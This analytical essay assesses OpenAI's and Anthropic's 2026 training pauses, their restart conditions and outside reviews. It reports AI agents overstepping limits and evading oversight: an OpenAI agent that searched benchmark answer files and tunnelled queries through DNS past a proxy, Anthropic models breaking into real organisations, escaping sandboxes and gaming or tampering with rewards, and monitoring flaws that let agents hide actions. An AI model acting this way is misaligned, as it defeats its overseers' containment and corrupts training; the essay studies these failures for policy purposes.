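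The value of being believed can change too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be competing over which was more attuned to safety concerns, while both reportedly prepared for trillion-dollar share offerings. If investors reward caution enough to make being believed worth 7 or more, the signal fails even if the lab has removed only 2 units of backlash.

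Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company contains both sincere and insincere people. A pause after an embarrassing incident is also weaker evidence of sincerity than it is in the model, because even an insincere lab would have to repair its systems. Anthropic's November delay, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is therefore probably better evidence of sincerity than any of the earlier pauses. Sincerity is also different from safety, since an insincere lab can still stop a dangerous run.

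### OpenAI's September pause

The September pause began with a training task in which an agent had to find information about the author of a blog post. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) relays OpenAI's account. The agent was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web, with no live access. When its searches failed, it guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files.

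The agent then tested the network. A proxy blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot, but the Domain Name System (DNS) service, which turns website names into addresses, could still reach the internet. The agent used that service to pass questions to an outside chatbot. After getting a correct answer about the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four were about ways to reach the web.

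The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert, though this one may not have had the priority that triggers those rules. Even so, a judge who checks only whether a lab has published its rules will miss failures like this one.

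OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It also said it would never resume training that model, even though its reward system had already penalised the behaviour correctly. This was a real sacrifice only if the model was a promising one rather than an experiment.

NDTV, citing OpenAI's blog post, dates the incident to 2 September, while Business Standard, citing the company's earlier incident report, dates it to 20 September. The later date fits The Tribune's quotation from the same blog post, which puts the restart on 1 October, after 11 days, so NDTV probably left out a zero.

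The 11 days seem to start on the day OpenAI stopped the affected run. If the Los Angeles Times is right that the general decision came only around 25 September, most of the work stopped for about six days.

#### Why OpenAI resumed

In its incident report, OpenAI said that before resuming it would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming of its systems. It was less specific in its statement to the press, where it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Anyone judging the pause should hold the company to the conditions in the report, although neither version specifies what result would be good enough.

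OpenAI says it met both conditions. It added blocking controls at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the September access, and limited DNS requests to an approved list. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving training and evaluation into offline environments and using its strongest models to attack the boundaries. Those models escaped from their sandboxes (isolated computing environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training.

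The testing was clearly serious, since it found ways out that OpenAI hadn't known about. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes could still exist that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only after the agent was out. The most useful evidence would be the results of a final round of attacks after the repairs, including the number of attempts and escapes.

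OpenAI's two conditions also covered only part of the problem. They concerned how well the company could contain a model, and did not require evidence that its other models would be less inclined to try to escape, even though OpenAI classes getting around restrictions as misalignment. In August it had asked for such evidence before its largest run, and Altman had told a reporter that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. An official worried about escapes could reasonably accept the September restart, but someone worried about why agents try to escape had little reason to.

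The red-teaming may also have required an exemption from the pause. OpenAI had paused tool use by its most capable models, yet it used its strongest models to attack its own systems. If those attacks took place before 1 October, security testing must have been exempt. Such an exemption is easy to defend because OpenAI needed the tests to resume safely, but it would have put a risky model to the same kind of work that had caused the trouble. The tests would also improve later models if OpenAI trained them on the successful escapes.

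#### What METR and Redwood reviewed

The day before OpenAI's post, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published a summary of their review of OpenAI's monitoring. Outsiders had not approved the restart, though someone reading the two together could easily think they had. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the review ran from 21 July to 11 August and assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July. The review could not have covered controls that OpenAI added in late September.

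Each group sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators did not verify this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

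The review does show that outsiders can find faults the company has missed. Anyone judging the pause therefore has reason to want a similar check before the next restart, with the evaluators free to publish whether they agree.

### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic paused after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped reinforcement learning on those models in "higher-risk" environments for several weeks. An environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring them, and a lab may train one model in many environments. Anthropic kept using those it considered less risky, so the models could keep improving during the pause.

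The lab used the time to build a classifier that detects when an agent is trying to escape, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It modified the classifier for reinforcement learning so that training would not reward models for evading it. It also moved its riskier internal cyber tests into stronger sandboxes and asked outside evaluators to check that the environment was sealed before each evaluation.

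By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still on hold until a person reviewed them, and others needed a new version of the classifier. Those conditions are fairly clear. But the public learned of the main pause only when it was largely over, so outsiders couldn't compare the restart with conditions set in advance. The pause had probably begun by mid-August, when Anthropic was saying that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

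In April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and had required each team to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its old job. It could have published similar criteria for RL in advance.

Anthropic had also slowed down earlier in the year without telling anybody. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. A lab that only wanted to look careful would have less reason to slow down in secret, because it would gain no reputation for it at the time. This counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, although the account is its own and it also had a commercial reason to act, since a model that cheats is a worse product.

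Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to Amodei that Anthropic had not released the logs of its incidents (Casar, 2026). Without them, he argued, nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. He also asked whether Anthropic would put comparable training runs or deployments on hold until METR had finished an independent review. Anthropic had already resumed most RL while it was still planning that review.

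Waiting for METR could have made the pause much longer, but it would have given an outsider some influence over the restart and might have produced better conditions for it. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. If it had made passing those audits its condition for restarting, a dangerous model could have met that condition.

Casar's letter also shows that not all officials want labs to hurry. A lab that weakens its pause to please the Pentagon may lose support in Congress.

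### The 2026 pauses compared

The table applies the four questions to these two pauses, to OpenAI's August pause and to Anthropic's November delay. It leaves out OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra because the hold stopped the model's release but not the growth of its capabilities.

| Pause | Growth that stopped | Who decided on resuming | Conditions stated beforehand? | Did exempted work use or improve the paused model? |
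|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | RL on models meant for deployment; the largest planned run. Effect on pretraining unknown | OpenAI | In outline for the largest run, with no pass mark. None known for the two-week halt | Yes. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under new controls |
| Anthropic, summer | RL in higher-risk environments. Share of all training unknown | Anthropic | Not in public for most of it; clear for the environments still on hold at the end of August | Probably improved it, through RL in other environments |
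| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models. Unknown whether this included pretraining | OpenAI | Yes, in outline, after the pause had begun; no pass mark | Security tests probably used the models. Unknown whether they improved them |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic | Partly. A date for review and two broad aims, with no pass mark | The model did not exist yet, but smaller research could improve it |

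The September pause looks the broadest, since OpenAI said it covered "all other training" of its most capable models. But when the company resumed, it mentioned only RL and internal use. Either pretraining never stopped or OpenAI did not think its restart worth announcing. How much the pause slowed the company depends heavily on which is true.

Each lab decided for itself when to resume, and no outsider is known to have had the power to object. This is the most consistent weakness in the table and the easiest to fix, because both companies have already promised to let in outside evaluators.

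The limits on the pauses aren't evidence that government pressure weakened them. Nothing public shows that either lab exempted work to please officials, and commercial pressure and the needs of safety research are enough to explain what continued. OpenAI, for example, moved safety and alignment work into its new environments first and kept its products running for every customer.

### Which concessions change the pause itself

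A concession is harmless if the lab would stop the same work and set the same conditions for restarting without it. Such a concession changes only how people receive the pause. Briefing an agency early passes this test, as do giving government testers a copy of the model in an isolated environment and explaining to an official how better security protects the weights. Supporting models the agency already uses also passes, provided those models don't have the fault that caused the pause.

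A concession weakens the pause if it puts stopped work back on the schedule or makes restarting easier. Using the halted training method to tune a model for the military does this, and so does giving an agency a model that the lab can't control. A promise to restart on a fixed date also weakens the pause, though less obviously. No work resumes when the lab makes the promise, but the restart now depends on a date instead of a safety condition.

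Some concessions at first affect only how a lab describes its pause, but later change the pause itself. For example, a lab might say it paused because of spies. If it then restarts once its weights are secure, even though its alignment work is unfinished, that explanation has changed the conditions for restarting. A government test also changes the pause if the lab lets a risky run continue while waiting for the result.

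In the signalling model, even a concession that changes only how a pause is received can make the pause less convincing. The lab can make up for this by accepting a cost that falls mostly on insincere labs. Suppose it has removed so much backlash that pausing costs a sincere lab 1 and an insincere lab 5, so both would pause for a benefit of 6. It then lets an outside evaluator block the restart. This might add only 1 to a sincere lab's cost, since it intends to meet its conditions anyway, and 4 to an insincere lab's. The totals become 2 and 9, so only a sincere lab would still pause, and the signal works again. Officials need not lose anything, because the evaluator has no say over the products they already use.

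### Is a partial pause worth having?

A partial pause may achieve more than a full one because it is more likely to last. Suppose a lab could stop all its dangerous work for 12 weeks, but lost contracts might force it to restart after two. Alternatively, it could stop 60 per cent of the work for the full 12 weeks, with no risk of reversal. The partial pause stops as much work as a full pause of 7.2 weeks (0.6 × 12). If the chance of reversal is *p*, the full pause lasts 12 − 10*p* weeks on average, so the partial one stops more work whenever *p* is above 48 per cent.

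That calculation treats all the work as equally dangerous. If the exempted 40 per cent accounts for 80 per cent of the danger, the partial pause is worth only 2.4 weeks, and the full pause is better unless reversal is at least 96 per cent likely. A lab should therefore care much more about which work it exempts than about how much. There is also little sign that reversal is likely. No official is known to have forced a lab to restart in 2026, though a pause of several months might have brought more pressure.

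Anthropic has some evidence that a narrow pause can address the source of the danger. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. If flawed environments cause much of the trouble, stopping training only in those could remove a large part of the risk while sacrificing much less than a full pause would.

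Halting just the flawed environments works only if the lab can tell which ones are flawed. Anthropic says its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and its detectors missed some bad environments. It also doesn't think cheating is the only cause of misalignment. A halt limited to known problems lets unknown ones continue, whereas a complete halt would have stopped those too for as long as it lasted.

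The objection about trust is harder to quantify. When OpenAI announced its August pause, tbreak reported that Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, dismissed it as "safety by press release" and questioned how much a lab's voluntary measures can achieve without government supervision. Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the details and follow-through would matter. Axios pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, despite their pauses. If the public comes to think of a pause as a few weeks of maintenance, a lab that later needs to stop for a year will have trouble explaining that its pause is different.

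OpenAI's two pauses provide evidence for both sides. The company spent the summer strengthening its controls and restarted its largest run on 28 August, but another of its agents reached the internet 23 days later. A critic can fairly say that OpenAI resumed too soon. However, the September incident was much less severe, the company's monitoring raised an alert, and OpenAI stopped more work in response than it had in the summer. It also accepted a lasting demand on its computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring, which continues after a pause ends, used computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the model use it monitored.

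On balance, a partial pause is worth having if it stops the work that produced the danger and the lab is open about what continues. A weakness of the 2026 pauses was that each depended on the lab noticing a problem and choosing to respond. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of an AI standards nonprofit, told Nolan that they were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad-hoc decisions. A lab can move toward this on its own by publishing, before the next incident, which findings would make it pause, which work would stop, and who outside the company would have to agree before that work resumed.
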